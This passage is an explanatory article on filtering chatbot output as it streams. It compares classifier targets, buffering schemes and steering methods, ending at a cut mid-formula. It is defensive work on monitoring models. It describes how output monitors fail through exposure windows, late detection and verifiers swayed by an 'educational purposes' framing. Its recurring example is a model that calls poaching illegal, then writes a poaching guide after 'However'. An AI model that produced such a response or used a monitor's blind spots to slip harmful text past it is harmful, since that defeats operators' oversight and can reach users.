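# Filtering AI output while it streams and halting a response partway

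## How a response is filtered while it is being written

A streaming output filter is a program that checks a chatbot's answer as a language model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Companies use these filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some users word requests to get past the training, and innocent requests occasionally draw harmful answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe the filter as a second guardrail, outside the model, for what the training lets through. Most moderation software expects a finished text, such as a comment or a post, but users usually see a chatbot's answer while the model is still writing it.

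### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To produce text, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer ends. Given "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is added, it assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

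Each step needs the token from the step before, so the steps cannot run in parallel, according to course notes from Calvin University. Long answers therefore take a while, and there is no finished draft for a filter to inspect early. At any moment, the only text that exists is the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far.

A model that writes 60 tokens a second takes 15 seconds to finish an answer of 900 tokens, or roughly 550 words. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the OpenAI API by default generates the entire output before sending any of it, so the user waits the full 15 seconds. If the developer turns streaming on, the API sends the text in pieces as the model writes it. The benefit is usually measured by time to first token, which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time from sending the prompt to the model's first token of output.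 If that time is half a second, the user can start reading after half a second instead of 15. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers that a first token in under a second keeps a product feeling fast even when the whole job takes several seconds.

A filter that holds text back makes the user wait longer for text to appear, but it doesn't change Anthropic's figure, because the model still produces its first token at the same time. The time to the first token displayed includes this delay, so it is the more useful measure for anyone running a filter.

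### From prompt to halt

One response that Li and colleagues discuss opens by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities. It continues with "However" and then gives a step-by-step guide for people determined to poach anyway. Suppose this response is 900 tokens long and the "However" comes at token 200.

The prompt check comes first and is easier. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt check has the full text, whereas an output check during streaming has to judge a partial answer. A mild question about wildlife law, for example, passes the prompt check, and the guarded model (the model whose output the filter watches) starts writing. As the prefix grows, a streaming classifier repeatedly scores it for harmfulness. Other software passes the text on to the user, before or after the score comes back. If the score gets too high,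 the filter halts the response by stopping the generation, the delivery, or both.

The classifier that produces the score is usually a neural network, built of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer and passes it on, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates. These intermediate numbers are called hidden activations. The guarded model has hidden activations too, and some filters use those directly instead of the text. The classifier multiplies its last activations by learned weights and adds the results. The sum, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95.

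The filter acts when a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses 0.5, the textbook default, but an operator has no reason to keep that value. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also produces more false positives, harmless responses that the filter flags. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more harmful text. OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can trigger its moderation model, because it may discuss the harmful request. In the same guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

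A streaming filter needs a stricter count of false positives than usual. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe response as wrongly flagged if the filter flags it at any prefix. This is the right count if every flag halts the response, because a single wrong flag is then enough to ruin a 900-token answer.

The classifier's weights come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. For each example, the training software computes a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review that a classifier assigns a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36. If it is negative, the correct label had a probability of only 0.30, and the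 loss is 1.2. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones. The procedure does not reward good performance on kinds of text missing from the training set, which matters a lot for streaming filters.

### Three ways to deliver the text

The most cautious arrangement is to write the whole response, check it once, and only then show it. For the 900-token answer, the user waits 15 seconds plus the time the check takes, then sees either all of it or none of it. If the classifier catches the poaching guide, nobody outside the company reads any of it. The guarded model has still taken nearly 12 seconds to write 700 tokens that the operator will throw away. Yu and colleagues list this waste among the drawbacks of checking at the end.

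Operators who want streaming and can accept a short delay can hold back a small amount of text and check it in chunks. In SentGuard, each chunk is a sentence. Tokens collect in a buffer until a sentence is complete, then the filter scores the response up to that point, and the sentence is displayed only if it passes. The guarded model writes the next sentence during the check. The user first waits for the opening sentence to be written and checked. At 60 tokens a second, writing a 25-token sentence takes about 0.4 seconds. After that, the display runs one sentence behind the model, and the user notices no further delay as long as each check finishes before the next sentence does, because 60 tokens a second is more than thirty words a second, much faster than anyone reads.

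The buffer cannot recall a sentence it has already released, so it only holds back harmful text that the filter recognises while the text is still in the buffer. If the filter fires on the sentence that begins with "However", the user has read only some accurate remarks about poaching. If the filter's score doesn't cross the threshold until two sentences later, the user has already read the beginning of the guide.

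The remaining arrangement shows every token at once and lets the check run behind. It adds no waiting at all. It does create what Kavumba and colleagues call an exposure window, during which unsafe text may already be on the screen with no verdict yet. How long the window stays open depends on the filter. If each verdict takes half a second, about 30 further tokens appear in the meantime. If the verdict comes only at the end, the whole guide appears, and its first lines have been readable for nearly 12 seconds by the time anything happens. A developer who streams from OpenAI's API and relies on the moderation scores that come with the response is in that position, because those scores arrive only after the full output is available. The interface can still withdraw the text, but the user may have read or copied it by then. (Commercial filtering services commonly offer both chunked and after-the-fact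 checking, as buffered and asynchronous modes.)

How often to check is a separate decision from how much to hold back, although the two tend to be related. An operator could score every token and still hold back a sentence, or score once a sentence and show everything immediately. Frequent checks take more computation. Checking the 900-token answer at every token requires 900 calls to the filter, compared with 36 if it is checked after every 25-token sentence. The gap widens if the filter has to reprocess the whole prefix at each check, which Li and colleagues note happens when developers use an ordinary moderation model this way. Leaving the prompt aside, 900 such checks process about 405,000 tokens, 36 checks process under 17,000, and a single check at the end processes 900. A classifier that runs in step with the guarded model, keeping its earlier computation and processing only the newest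 token, avoids most of this repeated processing.

### Why fragments are harder to judge

The easiest way to build a streaming filter is to take a classifier made to score complete responses and run it on each prefix as if it were the whole answer. Li and colleagues name two open-source guardrail projects that do this, from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI. It works less well than one might hope because the classifier was trained only on complete texts and never had to learn how much weight to give an unfinished sentence. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must", from Kavumba and colleagues, contains no instructions yet and could begin a working recipe, a joke, or a paragraph on why people get caught. OpenAI similarly warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate.

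Li and colleagues trained classifiers on complete responses, then tested each on complete responses and on prefixes of increasing length. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines how many of a classifier's labels are right with how many cases it finds, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. For a classifier built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, macro F1 fell from 98.2 on complete responses to 87.8 on prefixes. The classifier caught about 98% of harmful responses in both tests, but the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to about 21%. With the 7B version of the same model, that share rose from about 7% to 37%.

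Some of that increase would occur even with a classifier that handled fragments well, because each of the hundreds of checks is another chance for a mistake. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the fragments being unfamiliar. But an operator who reuses a full-response classifier gets both effects, so the combined figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to reuse it.

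The size of the penalty also depends on the text. WildGuard, an open-source moderation model, has an F1 of 95.4 on complete responses in the test set that Yu and colleagues built, but it flagged at least one prefix of 45% of the safe responses. On XSTest, an older public benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the figure was under 6%. The 45% is probably near the high end, because the first test set includes the model's written-out reasoning before its answer, which gives a filter more unfinished thoughts to misjudge, and because Yu and colleagues designed the set alongside their own competing filter. Still, a good score on complete responses is weak evidence of how a classifier will behave on a stream.

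False positives matter more because the filter cannot reverse a halt. After letting a response continue, it can still halt at the next token or sentence if the text gets worse. But suppose the score jumps at token 300 because a sentence about poisons is half finished, and the rest would have been "so keep them away from children". If the filter halts there, the model never writes the words that would have lowered the score. The operator can ask the model to try again, but that produces a different response, and the user has already watched the first one stop. The operator also cannot determine from the logs whether the halt was right, because the rest of the response was never written.

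## What a score on a partial response should predict

Whether a halt at token 300 was a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the score at that point to measure. A person can usually label a finished response as harmful or harmless, but a prefix has no such label of its own. Anyone who trains a streaming classifier therefore has to decide what the score for a prefix should predict. Developers have used three different targets, and the correct score for the same text can be 0 under one and 0.6 under another.

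### Three targets

The finished-response target is the probability that the response will be harmful once it is complete, given the prompt x and the prefix:

A(x, prefix) = P(finished response is harmful | x, prefix)

To train a score that predicts the label of the finished response, a developer copies the label of each finished training response onto all of its prefixes. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use this target, according to Kavumba and colleagues. The classifiers produce their scores with a value head, a small output layer that gives one score per token position.

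The boundary target is 1 if the prefix already contains harmful text and 0 if it doesn't. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, call the start of the earliest harmful passage the onset, o, and label the prefix that ends at token t as follows:

B(x, prefix) = 0 if t < o, and 1 if t ≥ o

A harmless response has no onset, so all its prefixes get 0. A response that refuses and then gives the procedure anyway has its onset where the procedure begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the open filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also uses a boundary target.

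The forecast target is the expected harm of the ways in which the response might continue:

V(x, prefix) = E[J(x, prefix + continuation)], with the continuation drawn from q

Here J is a judge, usually another model, that scores a completed response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). E is the average over possible continuations, and q is whichever model or models generate them.

### One opening, a hundred endings

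Suppose a training set contains 100 responses to the question about poaching, all with the same first 200 tokens, ending in "However". Twenty go on to give the guide for poachers, and the other 80 go on to something harmless, such as how parks recruit former poachers as rangers.

Under the finished-response target, the classifier gets the same input 100 times, with 20 harmful labels and 80 harmless ones. It has to give the same score s every time, so its average cross-entropy loss is

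L(s) = −0.2 ln(s) − 0.8 ln(1 − s)

The slope of this function is −0.2/s + 0.8/(1 − s), which is zero at s = 0.2. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 0.93 for an overconfident 0.01. Training therefore pushes the score towards 0.2, the share of these responses that end badly.

The boundary target is 0 for all 100 responses at token 200 because no instructions have appeared yet. It would still be 0 for all of them if 99 were about to turn harmful. A few tokens later, the guide begins in 20 of the 100 responses, and their labels switch to 1.

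The forecast target V is undefined until we specify which model writes the rest of the response, and the same partial text can have different values depending on that choice. If the models that wrote the training responses also write the continuation, V is 0.2, which matches the finished-response target. (The label of a finished response is in effect a forecast based on a single continuation, the one in the training set.) If the assumed writer has had little safety training and produces the guide 60% of the time, V is 0.6. If it is a well-behaved guarded model that returns to conservation 98% of the time, V is 0.02. If half the continuations come from each of these two models, V is 0.31.

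If an operator guards one model and uses that model as q, the classifier may miss jailbreaks, because a jailbreak makes the model continue differently from usual. The sampled continuations will show the danger if the training prompts include the jailbreak. Otherwise, the classifier learns from ordinary conversations that the model nearly always recovers, and it gives a low score even when the model is about to continue harmfully. If q is a very compliant model instead, half the openings on a sensitive topic look dangerous. Kavumba and colleagues warn about both problems, and use a mixture of models partly for this reason.

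The finished-response target also depends on the writer, though less visibly, because some model wrote the training responses. Lenin and colleagues, for example, got many of their harmful responses from models with weakened safety training. If a developer adds 60 more harmful responses with the poaching opening, the correct score for that opening rises from 0.2 (20 of 100) to 0.5 (80 of 160), even though the opening hasn't changed. Of the three targets, only the boundary target stays the same whoever writes the next sentence.

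### What each target buys

The main attraction of the finished-response target is that public datasets already label whole responses, so nobody has to sample continuations or mark where the harm starts. Kavumba and colleagues object that it wrongly labels generic openings like "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful response. That is true of the individual labels, but plenty of harmless responses also begin with "The", and training with cross-entropy teaches the filter to predict the share that are harmful. The objection matters when the prompt strongly predicts whether the response will be harmful. If 95 of 100 training responses to a certain kind of request are harmful, 0.95 is the correct score for "The", and the filter will halt a safety warning at its first word.

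A developer could instead apply the label only at the last token. *Kelp* (2025), a streaming filter that reads the guarded model's internal states, avoids this because a classifier trained this way learns to be right only at the end, and so flags harm late. Kelp's training pushes the scores of the last few tokens towards the response's label and those of the first few towards harmless. This reduces early false alarms but assumes that harm doesn't come first.

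The boundary target is the easiest to defend to a user or an auditor, because the operator can point to the passage that caused the halt and a reviewer can check it without guessing what the model would have written. In some cases, people still disagree about where analysis becomes a usable procedure. Lenin and colleagues left responses out of training when their two judges disagreed. The main drawback is that the filter can't properly fire until the response contains some harmful text. For the most severe categories, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer of output.

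A classifier trained on boundary labels can also fail to learn the boundary. In the main HaloGuard training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses are harmful from the first token. For these responses, B is 1 at every position, so the labels are the same as those from the finished-response target. The classifier can then do well by judging the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway and the other stayed safe. Their first model flagged the harmful response alone in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe one alone. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset of harm, which would look like an ability to predict harm if the test included only harmful responses.

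Forecasting lets an operator halt a response before the harm is written, using a score to weigh the risk of missing a harmful response against the risk of a wrong halt. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrong halt would have equal reason to halt or continue at a score of 0.1. But even correct forecasts lead to halting some responses that would have ended well. If a perfectly accurate filter halts responses whenever V reaches exactly 0.5, half of those it stops would have been harmless.

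Using V to decide whether to halt is also a problem because V measures the expected harm if the response runs to the end unfiltered, when in practice the filter can still halt it at a later token. In the poaching example, waiting for one more sentence separates the 20 guides from the 80 harmless responses. If the operator is already holding back a sentence, the user sees nothing harmful during the wait, so a boundary filter that detects the guides promptly does better than a forecaster that halts all 100 responses. Forecasting is more useful when text goes straight to the screen, or when boundary filters tend to detect harm late or not at all. How often boundary filters fail in this way is an empirical question.

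### StreamGuard

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, is the most direct test of the forecast target. They took prompts and responses from four public safety datasets and cut the responses to unsafe prompts at many points, spaced more widely after the start to save computation. Four open models (the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5) each wrote four continuations from every cut. Qwen3Guard-8B, a full-response classifier, then scored the 16 completed responses in its strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe. The average score was the target for that prefix, so four clearly harmful continuations and twelve clearly harmless ones would give 0.25. The final token kept the label of the real response.

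Averaging verdicts on 16 continuations gives a much less noisy target than using one. If the true value is 0.2, a single 0-or-1 verdict has a standard error of 0.4, while the average of 16 independent verdicts has a standard error of 0.1. The classifier is a Llama 3 model with a linear layer and a sigmoid at every token position. Cross-entropy works with fractional targets as well as with labels of 0 and 1. At test time, a response is flagged once two consecutive tokens score above 0.5.

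Kavumba and colleagues sampled no continuations for safe prompts, because in their datasets unsafe responses come only from unsafe prompts. As a result, StreamGuard was not trained to forecast harmful answers to innocent questions, which are one of the reasons for having an output filter.

The table compares the 8B versions of StreamGuard and its main baseline, Qwen3Guard-Stream, along with StreamGuard variants that differ in how the targets were made. The F1 column is an average over six public sets of labelled responses. The next three columns come from 813 harmful responses, each marked with the sentence where the harm begins. A filter is on time if it fires by the end of that sentence. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest responses that the filter flagged.

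| Filter (8B) | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of 16 continuations | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation only | 79.0 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B continuations | 80.9 | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, Qwen2.5 7B continuations | 80.4 | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

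The last two rows show the effect of the choice of q. The classifier and the original responses are the same, and only the model that wrote the continuations differs, yet the share of late or missed responses goes from 6.2% to 14.1%. Training on the worst continuation instead of the average catches more harm sooner, but flags 1.5 times as many harmless responses.

StreamGuard has a modest lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream in catching harmful responses on time, and the whole lead comes from missing fewer of them. Despite the word "forecasting", it was no more likely to be on time for the responses it caught (97.4%, compared with 97.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream). The test leaves little room for firing earlier, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. All 813 responses are harmful, so a filter that flagged every response at its first word would get a perfect score. The XSTest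 column partly guards against this by showing how often each filter flags harmless responses. StreamGuard does very slightly better there at 8B, but the 3B StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of the harmless responses, compared with 4.9% for the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream.

A fairer comparison uses two 0.6B-parameter models from the same family. Forecast targets attach to stretches of text, not token numbers, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse their Llama 3 targets to train a Qwen3 model, which can be compared with the Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size. On the timing test, the forecasting model missed 4.7% of harmful responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, the boundary model, missed 9.6%. The two flagged nearly the same share of harmless XSTest responses (7.2% and 7.1%), and their averages on the six response sets were close (79.4 and 78.8). Their training data still differed, but this is better evidence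 for forecasting than the 8B result.

### FreoStream

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) uses forecasts to cancel halts rather than trigger them. Its premise is that token filters overreact to individual words. For example, "How to overdose" sets off the filter at "overdose", even in a passage about preventing overdoses.

FreoStream runs a retrained version of the 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Stream on every token. When this filter flags something, a verifier starts running alongside it. The verifier is the same small model with a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights trained for one job. It summarizes what will probably come next, reasons about whether the prefix and the predicted text together are safe, and gives a verdict. The system halts the response only if the verifier also flags it.

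To train the verifier, Wang and colleagues ran the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream over responses to jailbreaks, harmful questions and harmless but sensitive questions, and kept the ones it flagged. GPT-4o read each response up to the flag and predicted the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the prediction with the actual rest of the response, and the team discarded poor matches. GPT-4o then wrote the safety reasoning, with instructions to match the known label. This produced 6,240 examples, of which a little under half were false alarms.

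The verifier's forecast differs from V because GPT-4o was instructed to predict the most likely continuation and disregard rare ones. After the poaching opening, the most likely continuation is about conservation, so the summary omits the 20% chance of a guide, which V counts as 0.2. This omission matters less for a verifier than it would for a filter working alone, because the token filter keeps running and can fire again if the guide starts.

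Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge how often attacks still produced a harmful answer and how often harmless questions ended in a refusal. When GPT-4o was the guarded model, the original 0.6B filter let through 17.2% of attacks and refused 28.4% of harmless questions. FreoStream let through 12.5% and refused 7.2%. Without the verifier, its retrained filter let through 12.0% and refused 28.7%, so the verifier removed three quarters of the refusals and let through about half a percentage point more attacks. With DeepSeek-R1 as the guarded model, adding the verifier reduced refusals from 20.9% to 9.4%, while the share of attacks let through went from 6.5% to 6.4%. The verifier can only cancel halts, so it cannot stop additional attacks, and that 0.1-point drop gives some idea of the noise.

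Some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions, since the training data includes questions from OR-Bench and one of the four refusal tests is a hard subset of that benchmark. But refusals also fell on the other three tests, for example from 31.4% to 6.6% on OverBench, so the effect isn't limited to OR-Bench. More seriously, Wang and colleagues don't show the effect of raising the original filter's threshold, which also reduces refusals and requires no extra computation.

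The drop in attacks comes from the retraining, and here the method may be simpler than it looks. Each training step computes two gradients, or directions in which to change the filter's weights: g_s from token-level safety labels and g_r from the reasoning examples. It keeps only the part of g_r that lies along g_s, which is c·g_s for some number c, and adds it to g_s with a weight λ. The result is

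g_s + λ·c·g_s = (1 + λc)·g_s

As the formula stands, the reasoning examples change the size of each training step but not its direction. Much of the benefit could therefore come from ordinary extra training on token labels from the larger 8B filter. The published ablation removes the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the reasoning examples.

The guarded model keeps writing while the verifier generates up to 1,024 tokens before reaching a verdict. Wang and colleagues found the total running time close to that of the plain token filter, but they didn't count the harmful tokens released while the verifier was running. Their example of a success is also a little worrying. A user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud "for educational purposes", the token filter fires, and the verifier lets the response continue because of the educational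 framing. That may well have been right in this case, but an educational excuse is a standard way to disguise a harmful request.

### What the comparisons settle

The results support two fairly narrow claims. A filter trained on forecasts can miss less harm than a well-known boundary filter of the same size without flagging noticeably more harmless text. A verifier that accounts for the likely ending can undo most of the false alarms of an oversensitive token filter, but it lets slightly more attacks through.

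Published comparisons don't show which target is best. Among these streaming filters, HaloGuard 2.0, a boundary filter with 0.8B parameters, has the highest published average on the six response sets, at 83.6. The 8B StreamGuard averages 81.9. But Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's thresholds on those same sets and built part of its training data from the model's mistakes on them. Choosing the thresholds on one half of the sets and testing on the other gives 83.3. They didn't test StreamGuard, and neither did Wang and colleagues. In every comparison, the systems also differ in training data, and usually in underlying model, as well as in target.

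A clean test would train one model three times on the same responses, once for each target, and set the thresholds so that all three versions halt the same share of harmless responses. The test set would need responses that turn harmful halfway, each paired with a harmless response that has the same opening. When a response is harmful from the first word, the finished-response and boundary labels are identical, and a forecaster has nothing left to predict. The 332 HaloGuard pairs come close to this, but they come from the same process as HaloGuard's corrective training data, which gives HaloGuard an advantage. StreamGuard and FreoStream have no published results on them.

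## Prefix scorers that steer generation instead of stopping it

Before StreamGuard, researchers were already scoring unfinished text for controlled text generation, which aims to make an existing language model write with a chosen attribute without retraining it. The attribute might be a formal style, a given topic or the absence of insults. A scorer estimates whether the text will have the attribute, and the software uses that estimate to change the probabilities of the next token. By 2023, researchers in this field had used both the finished-response label and the expected harm of continuations, in slightly different forms.

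An early method, PPLM, changes the model's hidden activations. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small classifier to GPT-2. Before each new token, PPLM calculates how to shift the stored activations from earlier tokens to raise the classifier's score. It shifts them slightly, usually three to ten times, and then the model generates the token. Extra terms keep the output close to what GPT-2 would have written without steering, because the text otherwise degenerates.

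PPLM raised the share of passages that human judges found on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%. Choosing the best of several unsteered passages raised it to only 15.8%. With a toxicity classifier attached, PPLM cut the share of toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke racist text. Toxicity also fell on two of three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, but it rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

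PPLM is also very slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM on a larger GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without it. With PPLM, a 900-token answer would take about 47 minutes.

### FUDGE

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, left the activations alone and changed only the next-token probabilities. Their rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let a be the attribute and x a candidate for the next token. The probability that x comes next and the finished text has the attribute can be written in two ways:

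P(x | prefix, a) · P(a | prefix) = P(a | prefix + x) · P(x | prefix)

The factor P(a | prefix) is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it only rescales the results:

P(x | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix + x) · P(x | prefix)

The language model already supplies the last factor. A classifier supplies the other.

Suppose the attribute is "the finished answer is harmless", and the response about poaching has just reached "However". The model gives "if" a probability of 0.7 and "parks" a probability of 0.3. The classifier scores the two resulting prefixes 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each word's probability by its prefix's score gives 0.14 and 0.27. Dividing these by their sum, 0.41, gives new probabilities of 0.34 for "if" and 0.66 for "parks".

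It may seem odd that the dangerous-looking word still comes up a third of the time. But a fifth of the answers that begin that way are harmless, and the rule applies again at the next token. If we multiply the rule over a whole response, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving

P(response | prompt, a) = P(response | prompt) · P(a | response) / P(a | prompt)

P(a | response) is zero for a complete harmful response, so with perfect scores the model would never finish one. Real scores are approximate, and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so Yang and Klein say it can't guarantee the attribute.

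Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier to predict whether the finished response would have the desired property. They compared it with an older method that boosts on-topic words at the next position. Across 420 passages on seven topics, they counted related words that weren't on the list given to the software. The older method averaged 0.14 such words per passage, worse than the 0.22 of unsteered GPT-2, because it tended to repeat the listed words. PPLM averaged 0.48 and FUDGE 0.59. FUDGE finished the set in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

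In a harder test, systems had to write the second line of the closing couplet for each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first. The new line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added the logarithms of the predictors' scores. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both PPLM and plain GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, because the checker used modern pronunciation. FUDGE's lines were less grammatical than plain GPT-2's, scoring 0.44 against 0.52 on an automatic measure.

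The third experiment, on translation, compared steering with rewriting afterwards. FUDGE raised the formality score of Spanish-to-English translations from 0.45 to 0.51, and their overlap with reference translations rose from 17.0 to 18.0. A separate model that rewrote finished translations reached a formality score of 0.96, but the overlap fell to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. None of the three experiments tested safety.

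*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents NADO, a method that starts with any yes-or-no test of a complete text. It trains a network to turn that test into guidance for each token, using samples from the base model and no extra labels. *DiNADO* (2023) later corrected flaws in NADO's design. StreamGuard makes its training targets in a similar way but doesn't steer generation.

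### Scoring every candidate cheaply

FUDGE's classifier has to score each candidate token separately. Even if it reuses its earlier computation, scoring a full vocabulary of more than 20,000 tokens takes one pass per token at every step, so Yang and Klein scored only 200 candidates per step.

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with two passes of a small language model trained to write clean text after one control code and toxic text after another. At each step, the model gives every token a probability under each code. If the text so far is equally likely to be clean or toxic, and a token has probability 0.02 under the clean code and 0.08 under the toxic one, Bayes' theorem gives a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2 chance that the extended text is clean. GeDi raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. On a toxicity scale from 1 to 3, average human ratings of 100 samples per model fell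 from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how Krause and colleagues trained the small model. Linguistic quality did not decline.

*DExperts* (2021) also uses small language models, an "expert" for desirable text and an "anti-expert" for undesirable text. It shifts the large model's probabilities towards the expert's and away from the anti-expert's. Generation takes two to three times as long as with the large model alone.

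### Controlled Decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats steering as a reinforcement learning problem. A complete response receives a reward r, such as the log-probability a classifier assigns to the response being safe. The value of a prefix, V, is the expected reward of the finished response. V is the same as the forecast target, except that higher values are better and the base model is always assumed to write the response.

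The next step is to choose new next-token probabilities π. They should lead to high-value prefixes without straying far from the base model's probabilities p, so Mudgal and colleagues maximise

λ · E[V(prefix + x)] − KL(π ‖ p), with x drawn from π

The KL divergence measures how far π is from p, and λ sets how much value is worth relative to staying close. The solution is

π(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(λV(prefix + x))

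If the same two tokens have values of 0.2 and 0.9, their probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3 when λ is 0. They become 0.54 and 0.46 when λ is 1, and 0.07 and 0.93 when λ is 5. An operator can change λ at any time without retraining the scorer. The method reduces to FUDGE's rule when λ is 1 and the value is the logarithm of the attribute probability.

Mudgal and colleagues trained the prefix scorer in two ways. In the first, which follows FUDGE, they sampled responses from the base model and trained the scorer to predict, from every prefix, the reward that the full response earned. The average of that reward over the base model's possible continuations of a prefix is V.

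The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, V("… However") is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. CD-Q computes this average from the scorer's current estimates and uses it as the training target. Only the target at the last token uses the actual reward, and further training passes that information back to earlier positions. The training text can come from any source, but the developer needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every position.

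The scorer can then adjust each token with the formula above, or it can score blocks of tokens. In the block-wise method, the base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens, the software keeps the block with the highest score, and the process repeats. This makes streaming possible because the user waits for only M tokens at a time, whereas the usual alternative, best-of-K, writes K complete responses before picking one.

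The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. In the first, the reward was the length of the response, and block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-K with K = 50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise steering hardly improved on the baselines, and block-wise steering helped substantially but didn't match best-of-K. Weak scorers may be part of the reason. Given two complete responses, they gave the higher score to the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them and 50% for guessing.

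The CD-Q scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. This is encouraging for anyone who often changes the model they are guarding, although all the models came from one family. Mudgal and colleagues still urged extreme caution about safety, where they had seen alignment methods behave inconsistently.

### Steering compared with halting

For a 900-token answer, a halting filter needs at most 900 scores, while FUDGE needs 180,000 if it scores 200 candidates per token. Block-wise steering with six candidates for each 32-token block needs only 174 scores, but the guarded model must generate about 5,400 tokens to deliver 900. Steering also requires control over how the model picks its tokens. An operator using someone else's API can cut the response off but usually can't change the token probabilities.

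Steering gives the user a complete answer with no visible break. If the scorer wrongly flags safe text, steering may change only a word, whereas halting cuts off the rest of the response. But a halt is a clear event that the operator can log, count and send to a reviewer. Steering spreads its effect over many small changes, so unless the operator saves the scores, there is no record that the model was heading for a harmful answer.

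Steering can also hide a high risk of harm, because it compares candidates only with one another. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the classifier estimates their chances of leading to a harmless response at 0.01 and 0.02. FUDGE picks the second twice as often and continues. A halting filter would estimate at least a 98% chance of harm and stop. With perfect scores, FUDGE would still find the rare harmless ending, but an approximate classifier can't be relied on to do that.

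The other problem is that steering usually acts on every response, including those that were fine. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main model. At full strength, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score for responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

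### Safety steering since 2025

Much of the recent work tries to intervene less often. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth adjustment with a threshold, c. Its scorer, an activation probe on the model writing the response, estimates the probability V that the response will end up safe. If a sampled token would take V below c, the software rejects it and tries another. If every candidate in the batch fails, it uses the one with the highest score. In the poaching example, setting c to 0.1 allows both tokens at their original probabilities, while setting it to 0.3 allows only "parks".

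They also proved a result that applies directly to halting. Let p now be the probability that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely. If V is exact, then for responses that would have ended safely,

P(V ever falls below c) ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

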